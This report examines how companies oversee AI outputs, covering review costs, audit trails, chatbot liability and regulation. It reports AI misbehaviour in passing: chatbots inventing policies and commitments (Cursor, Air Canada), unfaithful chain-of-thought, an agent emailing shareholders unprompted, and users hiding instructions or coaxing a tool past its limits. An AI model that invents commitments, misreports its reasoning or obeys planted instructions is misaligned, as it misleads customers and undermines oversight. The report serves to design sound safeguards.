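A confidence threshold that suits one type of document or language may not suit another. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026), models were underconfident on structured drug labels and overconfident on free-text radiology reports, so a threshold set on the labels would let through too many errors in the reports. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites research in which a single threshold accepted English requests more often than those in other languages. A company with sites in several countries may therefore need a threshold for each language.

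Jin and colleagues' scoring program gives fields on unfamiliar layouts a low score, so a person usually checks the first few invoices from a new supplier. This doesn't help when the meaning of a figure changes but the layout doesn't, such as when a supplier starts to bill in megawatt-hours. The manufacturer should therefore keep checking a random sample of the figures it accepts automatically. The results show whether the threshold still works and can be used to reset it.

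### When a check is worth its cost

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong decision. For a single figure, the calculation is short. If an undetected error would cost *L* and a review costs *k*, the review is worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs £3. With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 60%, the break-even loss is 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or £250. Reviewing all 2,000 figures costs £6,000 and finds 24 errors, which is £250 per error found.

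The same £3 buys very different amounts of protection in different places:

| Check | Error rate before the check | Share of errors found | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review of every figure | 2% | 60% | £250 |
| Second review, independent of the first | 0.8% | 60% | £625 |
| Second review with similar blind spots | 0.8% | 20% | £1,875 |
| Review of the 600 low-confidence figures | 5.7% | 60% | £88 |
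| Review of the 1,400 high-confidence figures | 0.4% | 60% | £1,167 |

If an error costs £500, the manufacturer should review the low-confidence figures, check random samples of the others and do without a second reviewer. If it costs £2,000, every check in the table is worthwhile.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If the reviewer wrongly changes one in 200 correct figures, and each such change costs as much as a missed error, the break-even loss for the first review rises from £250 to about £423.

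The loss from an error is the hardest number to estimate. A wrong figure for a small office may cost nothing, while the same mistake at the largest site could force the company to correct its published statement. Small errors can also add up to a material one, so the manufacturer has to consider the likely total error as well as each figure. It can instead ask whether an error in a given group would plausibly cost more than £250, which is easier to answer than exactly how much the error would cost.

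### Measuring the reviewer

All these results depend on the catch rate. If the reviewer finds 35 of the 50 errors that the manufacturer plants in a copy of the table, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few planted errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If the tool made 40 errors, the review would miss an estimated 12, with a range of about 8 to 18 across that interval.

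Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take about 320 planted errors. Planting them all in one table of 2,000 figures would make errors so common that the reviewer would probably find them more easily than real ones. It is better to plant a few in each of several reports and combine the results.

The test also helps to estimate how many real errors the table contained. If the reviewer finds 28 real errors and 70% of the planted ones, the table probably contained about 40 real errors (28 ÷ 0.7), so about 12 remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Swapped digits are easy to plant and easy to spot, so the manufacturer should copy mistakes the tool has made, such as readings from the wrong month.

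To test a second reviewer, the manufacturer can use the planted errors that the first one missed. If the second reviewer finds three of those 15, the detection rate is 20%, with an interval of about 7% to 45%. The test is too small to show precisely how much the second reviewer adds, but it makes full independence look unlikely.

### What the numbers leave out

These calculations don't cover the second electricity meter, because it is not among the 2,000 figures. To find it, the manufacturer still has to work from its list of meters, and if there are only a few hundred, it may as well check them all. This check will still miss any meter that is also missing from the list.

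Omissions are harder to count. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* uses conformal prediction to keep the important content in a summary, but someone must first label what is important in a set of examples. The guarantee is only as good as those labels, and people may disagree about them.

A draft's emphasis can mislead an investor even if every number matches its invoice. For example, the draft could open with the 6% fall in gas use and leave a large rise in diesel use to the last table. It is unclear what would count as one error in such a case, so there is no error rate to put into the formulas. Instead, the manufacturer can ask someone who did not work on the draft to compare it with the full table and write down what they think an investor would conclude from the draft.

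Some harms can't sensibly be priced. Wrongly refusing a £200 benefit payment may deprive a family of a fortnight's food, while the benefits office's own loss may be close to zero. If the break-even loss is £250, the office could decide that refusals of £200 payments aren't worth reviewing. But a claimant's right to have a person consider the case doesn't depend on the size of the payment. In such cases, the office has to settle first which decisions a person will review, and can use the calculations only to decide how to do that review well.

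## What an audit trail must record

An audit trail is a record that lets someone later reconstruct how a company produced, checked and approved an output. It should show where each figure or sentence came from, who checked it, what they compared it with and what they changed. Suppose an investor asks, a year after publication, why the manufacturer's statement reports 48,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity for one site in January. By then the analyst who checked the figure may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model, so the company can answer only if it kept an audit trail.

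Several similar kinds of record leave out some of this. A system log might show that the tool received a request at 10:42 and answered in four seconds, but not whether anyone compared the answer with the invoice. An explanation gives reasons for an output, such as which features of an accounting entry made it look unusual. It can help a reviewer decide what to check, but it is not evidence that anyone checked. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is also output and may be wrong. A label stating that AI generated a text does not show whether anyone reviewed it.

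### The record of one figure

Suppose the January invoice gives the site's consumption as 48,200.0 kilowatt-hours. The tool misses the decimal point and reads 482,000. A complete record of the figure might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Electricity invoice 20731, page 2, line "total consumption" |
| Retrieval | The tool searched the invoice folder by meter number and found one match |
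| Prompt and settings | Extraction prompt, version 7, with random variation turned off |
| Software | Exact versions of the model and the character-recognition program |
| Raw output | 482,000 kWh |
| Automated checks | Failed: about ten times last January's figure |
| Reviewer | Name and job title, 14 January, 10:42 |
| Examination | Opened page 2 and typed in 48,200 before seeing the tool's figure; three minutes |
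| Edit | 482,000 changed to 48,200 because the tool missed a decimal point |
| Approval | The energy manager approved version 3 of the table on 2 February |
| Later correction | On 9 June the supplier revised the invoice to 47,900 kWh; the company did not reissue the statement because the difference is 0.06 tonnes of carbon dioxide |

The raw output matters because the published figure does not show the tool's mistake. If the company kept only the published 48,200, it could not count the tool's errors or check whether other invoices from the same supplier caused the same error.

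The audit trail should also link each sentence to its sources. If the draft attributes the fall in gas use to new insulation, the record should point to the passage in the site manager's notes that supports this, and show whether the reviewer also looked at the furnace's operating records. A fixed identifier for each passage, as in the FRC's board-minutes example, helps these links point to the right passage.

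The manufacturer also needs an entry for the whole table, to cover omissions such as the second meter. This entry should show which list of meters an employee compared the table with, who drew up the list and which meters had no figure.

### Evidence that someone reviewed it

An approval with a name and time shows only that someone using that account clicked a button. A log of opened files is slightly better evidence. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Documenting evidence of the extent of review* (2018) describes software that automatically records who reviewed which documents and when, but a reviewer can open a document without reading it.

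Review times are better evidence of a sham review than of a real one. An analyst who approves 2,000 figures in 20 minutes, or 0.6 seconds each, can't have compared them with the invoices. An analyst who spends three minutes on one figure may have checked it carefully, or may have taken a phone call while the invoice was open.

Corrections are much stronger evidence, especially when the reason refers to something found only in the source, such as the decimal point. Written questions help for the same reason. The Canadian office has reviewers record any follow-up needed in a review note, and the person who prepared the work must respond to it.

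However, a careful reviewer of an accurate tool will make few corrections, so a low override rate can be consistent with real review. The manufacturer can get evidence that reviewers checked the figures the tool got right by having them enter their own reading before they see the tool's. Doing this for all 2,000 figures would be slow, so the manufacturer could use a random sample and add some planted errors.

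The company also has to show that the reviewer had the authority to act. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It says the evidence should instead include a named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

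In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a Michigan drug company a warning letter over a lack of review (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591*, 2026). According to Manufacturing Chemist, the company had used AI agents to write drug specifications, operating procedures and production records, and its quality unit had not reviewed or verified them. Even a perfect log of what the agents did would not have made up for the missing review.

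### An audit trail for the whole system

The record of the January figure refers to a model and a prompt, but does not show who approved them or what tests they passed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that covers this history. The paper argues that developers' tools already record versions and test scores, but often not who approved a change, on what conditions and why. That information tends to be scattered across emails and tickets.

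Their design has three layers:

- Capture: software automatically records events such as training, testing, deployment and changes of settings. People record their own decisions, including approvals, temporary exceptions to the rules and formal statements that, for example, testing is complete. Each decision has an owner, a reason and a scope.
- Store: the system adds every event to a single log in order of time, and nobody may edit or delete earlier entries.
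- Use: auditors check that the log is intact, then filter it by model, dataset or deployment to reconstruct what happened.

Every event in the log has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An organisation can add its own rules, for example that no high-risk system may go live unless the log already contains an approval.

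The researchers apply the design to two invented cases. In the first, a bank's assistant, BankGPT, recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The trail would show which model version and prompt template were in use, which customers had access and who had approved that access. The bank would still have to examine other logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice.

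In the other case, clinicians use an assistant called NoteAssist to draft visit notes, and a safety team notices delays in following up abnormal test results. The trail would show when the vendor or the hospital changed the templates and whether clinicians had to review the drafts. Investigators would also want to know how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged. They would still have to read patients' charts, because a trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

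The cases illustrate which questions people could answer with a trail, but they are not evidence that it works in a real bank or hospital. The researchers wrote a small open-source program that implements part of the design. They leave to future research how auditors would use such trails and whether they would change behaviour.

The design is also more detailed about the model than about individual outputs. It has no basic field for an invoice page or for what a reviewer compared, so the manufacturer would have to record these in the free-form "details" field.

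### How a log can reveal tampering

A manager who wants to hide a mistake might alter the log afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues' program makes this detectable with hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. The program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, which links the entries into a chain.

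A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the log has three entries: the tool's reading of 482 megawatt-hours, the reviewer's correction to 48 (rounded) and the approver's staff number, 7. The rule is:

new hash = last three digits of (3 × previous hash + entry)

Starting from zero, the hashes are 482, 494 and 489. If someone later changes the first entry to 48 to hide the tool's error, an auditor who recalculates the hashes will get 48, 192 and 583. These don't match the stored hashes, and the first mismatch shows where the change begins. Someone could easily cheat this toy rule by finding other entries with the same hash. The program uses SHA-256, a standard method for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

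Even with a chain, someone who controls the whole log could change an old entry and recalculate every hash after it, or delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the test. Keeping some hashes where the company can't alter them makes such changes detectable, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest using outside timestamping services. If the manufacturer sent its latest hash to its auditor every Friday, it could secretly rewrite only the entries made since it last sent one.

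The chain also preserves false entries faithfully. If an analyst records a check that never took place, the hashes will match perfectly.

### What the law requires

None of the main rules on such records directly covers the manufacturer's energy table, but they show what regulators expect elsewhere.

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically log events that help to identify risks and major changes and to monitor how the system works. Only certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data must log who verified the results. A tool that ranks job applicants could therefore meet Article 12 without logging who reviewed the ranking.

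activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months is short for an annual report. If the manufacturer deleted its extraction logs after six months, January's logs would be gone before the year ended.

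Auditing standards pay much more attention to people's work. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016) Audit Documentation* (2025), the UK version of ISA 230, requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand what the auditors did, what they found and how they reached their significant judgements. The file has to identify the items they tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it, when and to what extent. Spoken explanations can clarify the file but are not enough on their own.

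Auditors must complete the file within 60 days of signing their report. After that, they must give reasons for any additions or changes, and they may not delete anything during the retention period, which is ordinarily at least five years. The manufacturer could adopt the outside-reader test by giving an employee from another department ten figures and asking them to reconstruct each from the trail alone.

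The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains how audit firms can apply these requirements to AI without repeating everything in every file. The firm centrally records what a tool does, when staff may use it, how the firm tested it and when it approved or retired each version. Each audit file records the version used, the team's prompts and settings, how the team ensured that the input data was complete and accurate, and how it used the output. If the software allows only the latest approved version to run, the firm can record that control centrally and leave the version number out of the audit file.

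The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can record centrally. The manufacturer could likewise describe version 7 of its prompt once and link all 2,000 figures to that description. The guidance is not binding and allows much lighter records in some cases. For example, the use of AI matters less if auditors check every output against its cited source.

The US drug rules known as 21 CFR Part 11 concentrate on changes to records. The eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires companies to use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes an electronic record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. Written policies must also hold people responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures. According to IntuitionLabs' *21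 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide, the FDA does not fully enforce some of the audit-trail provisions.

Part 11 would require the manufacturer's trail to record the change from 482,000 to 48,200, but not that the analyst had looked at page 2 of the invoice. ISA 230's requirement to record the extent of a review is more useful for that.

### Outputs that nobody can reproduce

One objection to such records is that a generative model may give different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor can't reproduce the result. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft of European drug-manufacturing rules, excluded models that might give different outputs for identical inputs from critical uses, which ruled out generative AI for those uses. The European Medicines Agency has since been reassessing the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

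An audit trail has to show what happened, so it matters less whether the tool would produce the same output again, just as analysts aren't expected to write the same paragraph twice. An auditor can compare the saved reading of 482,000 with the invoice even if the tool would give a different figure the next time.

Repeated runs can still help to diagnose an error. If the tool misreads the January invoice in all 20 new attempts, the layout is probably the cause, and the manufacturer should check the supplier's other invoices. If the tool misreads it only once, the original error may have been due to chance.

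Because outputs vary, an employee could also run the drafting tool five times and keep the explanation that makes the company look best, which the final output alone would not show. The FRC's 2025 guidance lets auditors judge whether to document every run or only the last. ISA 230 lets them discard superseded drafts, but they must record how they dealt with information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. The manufacturer should at least record how many times it ran the tool and keep any output that contradicts the published one.

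### Models that vendors withdraw

When a vendor withdraws a model, the company using it can no longer rerun it. Some vendors also update their tools continuously without numbering the versions. The FRC expects an audit firm using such a tool to document how it ensures the tool remains suitable.

The manufacturer can prepare by saving the raw outputs and its test results while the model is available. It could also run the same 100 old invoices through the tool every month and save the results, which would reveal many changes the vendor didn't announce. After a withdrawal, it could no longer investigate why the model made a mistake, but it could still correct the figures from the invoices. The loss is more serious for a decision that depended on the model's judgement, such as a low ranking for a job applicant, because there may be no source that gives the right answer.

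### Personal and privileged data

A detailed trail can contain employees' names, applicants' medical details or a lawyer's confidential advice, and copying this into a permanent log creates new risks. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the main log hold mostly hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records that fewer people can open. This also makes deletion easier, because if the law requires the company to erase an applicant's letter, it can delete the letter from the separate store and leave the chain intact.

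A hash can reveal the value it stands for, because someone who knows that an entry is the hash of a salary could hash every plausible salary until one matched. The company can prevent this by combining the salary with a secret random value before hashing it. Legal advice should have its own restricted store from the start, since a company that mixes it with ordinary prompts may struggle to separate them when a court orders it to hand over its records.

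Reviewers have privacy interests too. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not be used as an excuse to monitor workers. The manufacturer needs to know whether an analyst had enough time to check the invoices, which doesn't require recording every mouse movement.

### Reasoning that may not be the real reason

The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests that a tool could display the chain of thought behind its output, so that auditors are less likely to misinterpret the output. But this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on such unfaithful explanations, "Language models don't always say what they think" by Turpin and colleagues.

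The manufacturer can have the surrounding software record what the tool did, so that it doesn't have to rely on the model's account. Suppose the model writes that it compared the January reading with last year's. The software's log can show whether the tool opened last year's file, but not whether the comparison influenced the answer. The model's written reasoning may be worth keeping as a clue to what went wrong, but it should not count as evidence that a check took place.

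### More records than anyone can read

The energy table alone would produce 22,000 entries, at 11 fields for each of 2,000 figures, and Ojewale and colleagues expect large systems to generate millions of records. Nobody will read them all, but most users of a trail only need to look up the history of one disputed figure. Software can search the whole log for patterns such as approvals within a second or edits after sign-off.

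The objection applies more strongly to the work of creating the records. The FRC warns that excessive documentation takes time away from work that would improve an audit more. Software can fill in most of the fields for the January figure automatically, so the company should ask its reviewers to complete only the few that need a person, mainly what they examined and why they changed the figure.

### A minimum record

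How much to record depends on how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to challenge the output later. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

| Stakes | Example | Minimum record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal estimate of next month's energy bill | The tool, the date, the output, its source files and the name of the person who used it |
| Medium | Energy figures in a monthly report to managers | Prompt and model versions, raw output, automated checks, which items a person compared with which source, and all edits |
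| High | Figures in the published statement, or the rejection of a job applicant | The exact page or passage behind each output, what the reviewer examined and concluded, reasons for edits, approval of a specific version, later corrections, and hashes stored outside the company |

For the published statement, the manufacturer should also keep the results of its planted-error tests and of its comparison with the list of meters. It should keep the records for as long as investors or regulators can challenge the statement, which may be several years.

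The manufacturer must choose the level before the work begins. ISA 230 cautions that documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate, and some of it is impossible to recreate. If the software overwrites 482,000 with 48,200 and nobody has saved the raw output, the evidence of the tool's mistake is gone.

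## AI that answers customers and investors without prior approval

A director can read a draft statement before it goes out, but checking each chatbot answer first would make investors wait. In the week after publication, the manufacturer's AI tool might answer 600 questions a day. At five minutes per answer, checking them all would take 50 hours a day, the work of about seven full-time employees. The company therefore has to get most of its assurance from limits it sets beforehand, automatic checks during use, and samples of answers that employees read afterwards.

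Checking a sample of answers after they are sent is weaker than sign-off because investors have already received them. Suppose 30 of 3,000 answers are wrong and an employee reads 300 at random. The employee will see about three of the wrong answers and miss about 27, leaving those investors misinformed. The company can search its log for similar mistakes and write to the people affected, but only if it saved the conversations and knows who the investors are.

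### Four arrangements

If AI drafts a reply and an employee sends it, ordinary sign-off can still work, because the employee can compare each draft with the published statement. The risk is that employees will have too many drafts to check properly, as with the benefits office's 90-second reviews. An employee who has to send 60 replies an hour will probably send many of them unread. The company then needs the same safeguards as for a tool that replies without human approval.

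In the second arrangement, AI chooses from text that people have already approved. The manufacturer might approve 80 standard answers. A person can vouch for every word of them, but not that the tool will choose the right answer for each question. For example, an investor who asks why last year's emissions figure changed might get an accurate answer about this year's figure. The company can test the tool on old questions, allow it to reply that it has no answer, and give each text an owner and an expiry date.

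AI can also compose its own answers within set topics. Nobody reads each answer before it is sent, but a person can approve in advance the topics, the documents the tool may use and the results of tests, which should include leading questions. Ordinary software can then compare the numbers in each answer with the published tables and hold back answers whose numbers don't match. Employees read a sample of the answers later. A manager could certify this process, but not the content of each answer.

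Finally, an agent can act and write on its own initiative, as some consumer agents launched in 2026 can. The manufacturer's agent might detect a changed figure and email 40 shareholders before the company has announced anything. A list of permitted topics is not enough when the agent writes without being asked a question. The company also has to limit which systems the agent can open, whom it can write to and how many messages it can send, and have a person authorise any irreversible step. Holding the agent's messages in the outbox for an hour may protect the company more than an off switch, which can't recall a sent email.

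### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

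Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

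PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* overstates the ruling by reading it as making companies liable for whatever their AI systems state on their behalf. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care, so a company with good evidence of testing and monitoring might have a defence. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy of them, so the decision doesn't settle whether a disclaimer could protect a company. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The airline also gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been generative AI.

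### Prior approval and later supervision at US brokers

US brokerage firms already have a rule that separates messages a person must approve in advance from messages a person can supervise afterwards. It comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains that Rule 2210 divides written messages into three categories:

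- Retail communications go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. With some exceptions, a principal, meaning a qualified supervisor, must approve each one before use.
- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days, and the firm can choose how to supervise it.
- Institutional communications go only to institutional investors, and the firm has a similar choice.

All three must be fair and balanced and must not mislead. For correspondence, a firm does not have to read every message before it is sent, but it must train its staff in its procedures, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures.

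In May 2024 FINRA confirmed that chatbot messages can fall into any of the three categories of communication. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* suggests that an individual's chat is probably correspondence, while a standard answer that reaches more than 25 retail investors in 30 days is probably a retail communication. This distinction works well for approved text, which a principal can read in advance, but is harder to apply when AI composes the answers. If 26 customers ask the same question and each receives the same advice in different words, it is unclear whether the firm has sent one retail communication or 26 pieces of correspondence.

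Whether a message needs prior approval also depends on its subject. A message that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services does not need it. The same chat might move from one standard to the other if a customer first asks how to change an address and then asks which fund to buy.

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement for prior approval, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Each firm would decide in written procedures which retail communications a principal must approve first. It would consider factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message makes a recommendation and whether similar messages have caused problems. The firm would have to monitor the rest and keep evidence that it had done so. Comments closed on 11 September.

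FINRA's data gives some support to each side. From 2023 to 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms filed after first use, and 10% did not fully comply with the rules. Principals were supposed to have approved all of these before use, so prior approval let through about 17,000 faulty messages, though some of the faults were only technical. Among filings by firms in their first year, 69% were faulty. New firms have to file a wider range of material, but their approvers' inexperience may also contribute. The data cannot show how many more faulty messages customers would have received without prior approval. FINRA accepts that its proposal may reduce oversight of some messages but expects no material loss of investor protection.

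Firms also need to capture messages to review them later, as Arroyave pointed out in a public comment supporting the proposal. The *GenAI* section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track model versions and have people regularly check for errors.

Agents make it harder to decide which safeguards a chatbot needs. FINRA's Greg Ruppert describes "conversational agents" at brokerage firms that answer questions and also carry out tasks across several systems (Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). A firm that tests only the answers would miss what the agent does in those systems. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. For agents, FINRA's 2027 oversight report suggests narrow access, detailed activity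 logs, clear authority to shut them down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. These suggestions are not new rules, and they leave a gap because an agent without access to payment systems can still promise a customer a payment by email.

### An investor asks about a restated figure

The manufacturer is not a brokerage firm, so Rule 2210 does not apply to it, but it can similarly separate answers that people approve first from answers they check later. Suppose last year's statement reported 50,000 tonnes of emissions, and this year's corrects that total to 50,600 tonnes because the company has since found the second electricity meter. An investor asks the tool why the figure changed and whether it will change again.

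One risk is selective disclosure, which means giving one investor important information that others don't have. If the tool can search internal emails, it might reveal that staff suspect missing meters at two more sites. Telling the tool not to reveal this is a weak control, because a persistent investor may get round the instruction. Giving the tool access only to published documents is safer. The company could also publish the main questions and answers every week, so that all investors see the same explanations. It should have someone ready to publish important information quickly if it leaks. For companies listed in the US, Regulation FD requires prompt publication after an accidental leak to investors.

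The answer may also contradict the published report. This year's emissions are 49,100 tonnes, a fall of 3.0% from the corrected total but only 1.8% from the old one. A tool that finds last year's statement first may give the investor 1.8%. The company should mark the old statement as superseded and have software insert figures from the current table. These steps would not catch a wrong explanation, such as one that blames a new emission factor instead of the missing meter. Investors are almost certain to ask why the total was restated, so a person should write and approve the explanation in advance.

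The tool might answer the investor's second question by promising that there will be no further restatements, although nobody at the company has decided that. Chatbots have made up commitments and policies before. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, an AI coding company, told a developer that each subscription was limited to one device. PYMNTS reports that no such policy existed.

An unintended promise can also start with a person's mistake. In 2026 a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a car. An employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the amount the customer still owed on the car as the dealership's offer, according to The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay 5000 extra for used X3* (2026). The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports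 that the dealership now leaves such transactions to people. No court ordered the payment, so the case is evidence of pressure from bad publicity rather than of a legal duty.

The manufacturer can set the tool to pass any question about the future to its investor-relations team. Software can look for words such as "will" and "guarantee", but it would miss "you can count on that", so employees should include questions about the future in their samples. It is also worth adding a notice that only the published statement is authoritative, but after *Moffatt* the company should not expect the notice to excuse a careless answer.

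### When AI summarises what people said

Companies and public bodies can also use AI to summarise the feedback they receive. Suppose the manufacturer consults 400 shareholders and neighbours about moving its emissions target from 2030 to 2035. Of these, 220 support the change, but 90 of them do so only if the company publishes yearly targets. A summary that reports 55% support gives an accurate count, but only 32.5% support the change unconditionally.

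A summary organised by how often a theme appears may leave out a point that only one person makes. One neighbour's report that a diesel generator runs every night may matter more than 100 letters of general approval. The summary can also hide who is speaking, such as whether 50 letters are identical copies from a campaign or were written separately, and whether a comment comes from a fund with 8% of the shares or from someone with ten shares and far fewer votes. People who reject the question itself, perhaps because they want the factory to close, may not fit any of the tool's themes.

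With 400 replies, the simplest approach is to read them all, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. Reading 40,000 would take 2,000 hours, so an organisation might have people read a random sample, every reply the tool could not classify, and every reply from the people the decision would affect most. English law requires public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously before they decide. A minister who has seen only a summary that omits the main objection would struggle to show that they had done so.

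People should know beforehand that AI will summarise their replies, so that they can state their conditions plainly, leave out personal details or ask to speak to someone instead. The main argument against telling them is that some may try to manipulate the tool, for instance by hiding instructions in their text or sending hundreds of AI-written replies. But organised campaigns would probably guess that an organisation uses AI anyway, so secrecy would mostly disadvantage ordinary respondents.

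Letting people correct the summary is useful if they can change only the account of what they said, not add new arguments or rewrite the overall conclusions. The manufacturer could send each person the two sentences that the tool wrote about their reply and allow two weeks for corrections. If a fund manager said the fund would vote against the directors unless the 2030 target stayed, and the tool wrote that they "raised some concerns about timing", they could object. Many people won't answer, and the company shouldn't treat their silence as agreement. Individual corrections also can't fix a misleading overall emphasis. Publishing the replies, with the writers' permission, would let others check the emphasis.

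### A right to reach a human

The European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026, gives people who buy financial services online a right to speak to a person. This is separate from the right to human intervention in automated decisions about individuals. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, customers dealing with chatbots or automated advice should always be able to reach a person before they sign a contract, free of charge and during business hours. After signing, they can ask for one in justified cases, provided this does not put an undue burden on the company. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the Irish version of these rules.

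LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reported that EU consumers had no general right to insist on dealing with a human. The directive would not give the manufacturer's investors this right either, because answering questions about a sustainability statement is not selling a financial service.

A person can help when the problem is unusual, when the customer can't use the chatbot easily, or when someone has to make a commitment on the company's behalf. Requests for a person also show the company where its chatbot fails. But reaching a person does not guarantee a correct answer. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate reduced fare, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against applying after travel. An employee who can see the chat is more likely to notice a chatbot's mistake, but also needs the authority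 to correct it.

The cost depends mainly on how many people ask. If the manufacturer's tool handles 3,000 conversations a month, 10% of investors ask for a person and each call takes 12 minutes, the calls take 60 hours. At £25 an hour, that is £1,500 a month. If everyone asked, the calls would cost £15,000 a month, and the company would save little by having a chatbot. The company could reduce the number of calls by making people wait an hour, but the right to ask for a person would then be of little use to anyone with a job.

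The argument for a right to a human reply is strongest when a wrong answer could cost the person a lot and they can't easily check it, as with a loan or insurance policy. It is much weaker for questions about opening hours. The EU's rule is consistent with this, since it gives customers the fullest access before they commit themselves. The manufacturer could offer investors a reply from an employee within one working day, which would cost less than staffing a phone line. The employee should be able to read the chat but should share only published information, so that investors who insist on a human don't learn more than the others.

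## Writing the requirement into rules

If a rule required only "appropriate human oversight" of AI, the manufacturer could claim to comply by having a manager initial the energy table without opening an invoice. If the rule required a person to check every output, employees would have to read 600 chatbot answers a day. Regulators usually try to avoid both results by sorting uses of AI into levels and requiring more human checking where an error would do more harm.

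### Four ways to scale the checks

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019, and the government revised it in June 2025. It covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit. The FDA, the US drug regulator, published its credibility framework as draft guidance in January 2025. The framework covers AI models whose results companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Annex 22 is the July 2025 draft of European drug-manufacturing rules. The newest scheme is *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026), from the island's financial regulator, the Jersey Financial Services Commission (JFSC). It explains how firms can apply existing requirements to AI and creates no new ones.

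| Scheme | Trigger | Levels | Human duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A department automates all or part of an administrative decision | Four, by impact on people | A person makes the final decision at the upper two levels | A published impact assessment, with peer review from the second level up |
| FDA draft | A company uses a model's results to support a regulatory decision about a drug | Risk depends on the model's influence and the decision's consequences | No fixed duty; human checks can reduce the model's influence | A plan for testing the model and a report of the results |
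| Annex 22 draft | A drug maker uses AI in production or quality control | Critical and non-critical uses | Qualified staff answer for generative AI's output, in non-critical uses only | Test records, and records of human review |
| Jersey guidance | A financial firm uses AI | Low, medium and higher impact | Oversight in proportion to the impact | A register of AI uses and, for AI-drafted regulatory reports, a reviewer's sign-off |

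The FDA's framework is the most useful of these for the manufacturer's energy table, although it excludes AI that only helps to write documents for the regulator. A company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then judges the consequences of a wrong answer and the model's influence, meaning how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. In one of the FDA's examples, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. An underfilled vial could harm a patient, but the drug maker also measures the volume in a sample of vials by other means, so the model's influence is lower. If the model's testing is inadequate for the risk, the company can add other evidence, test the model more, add controls or stop using it for that purpose.

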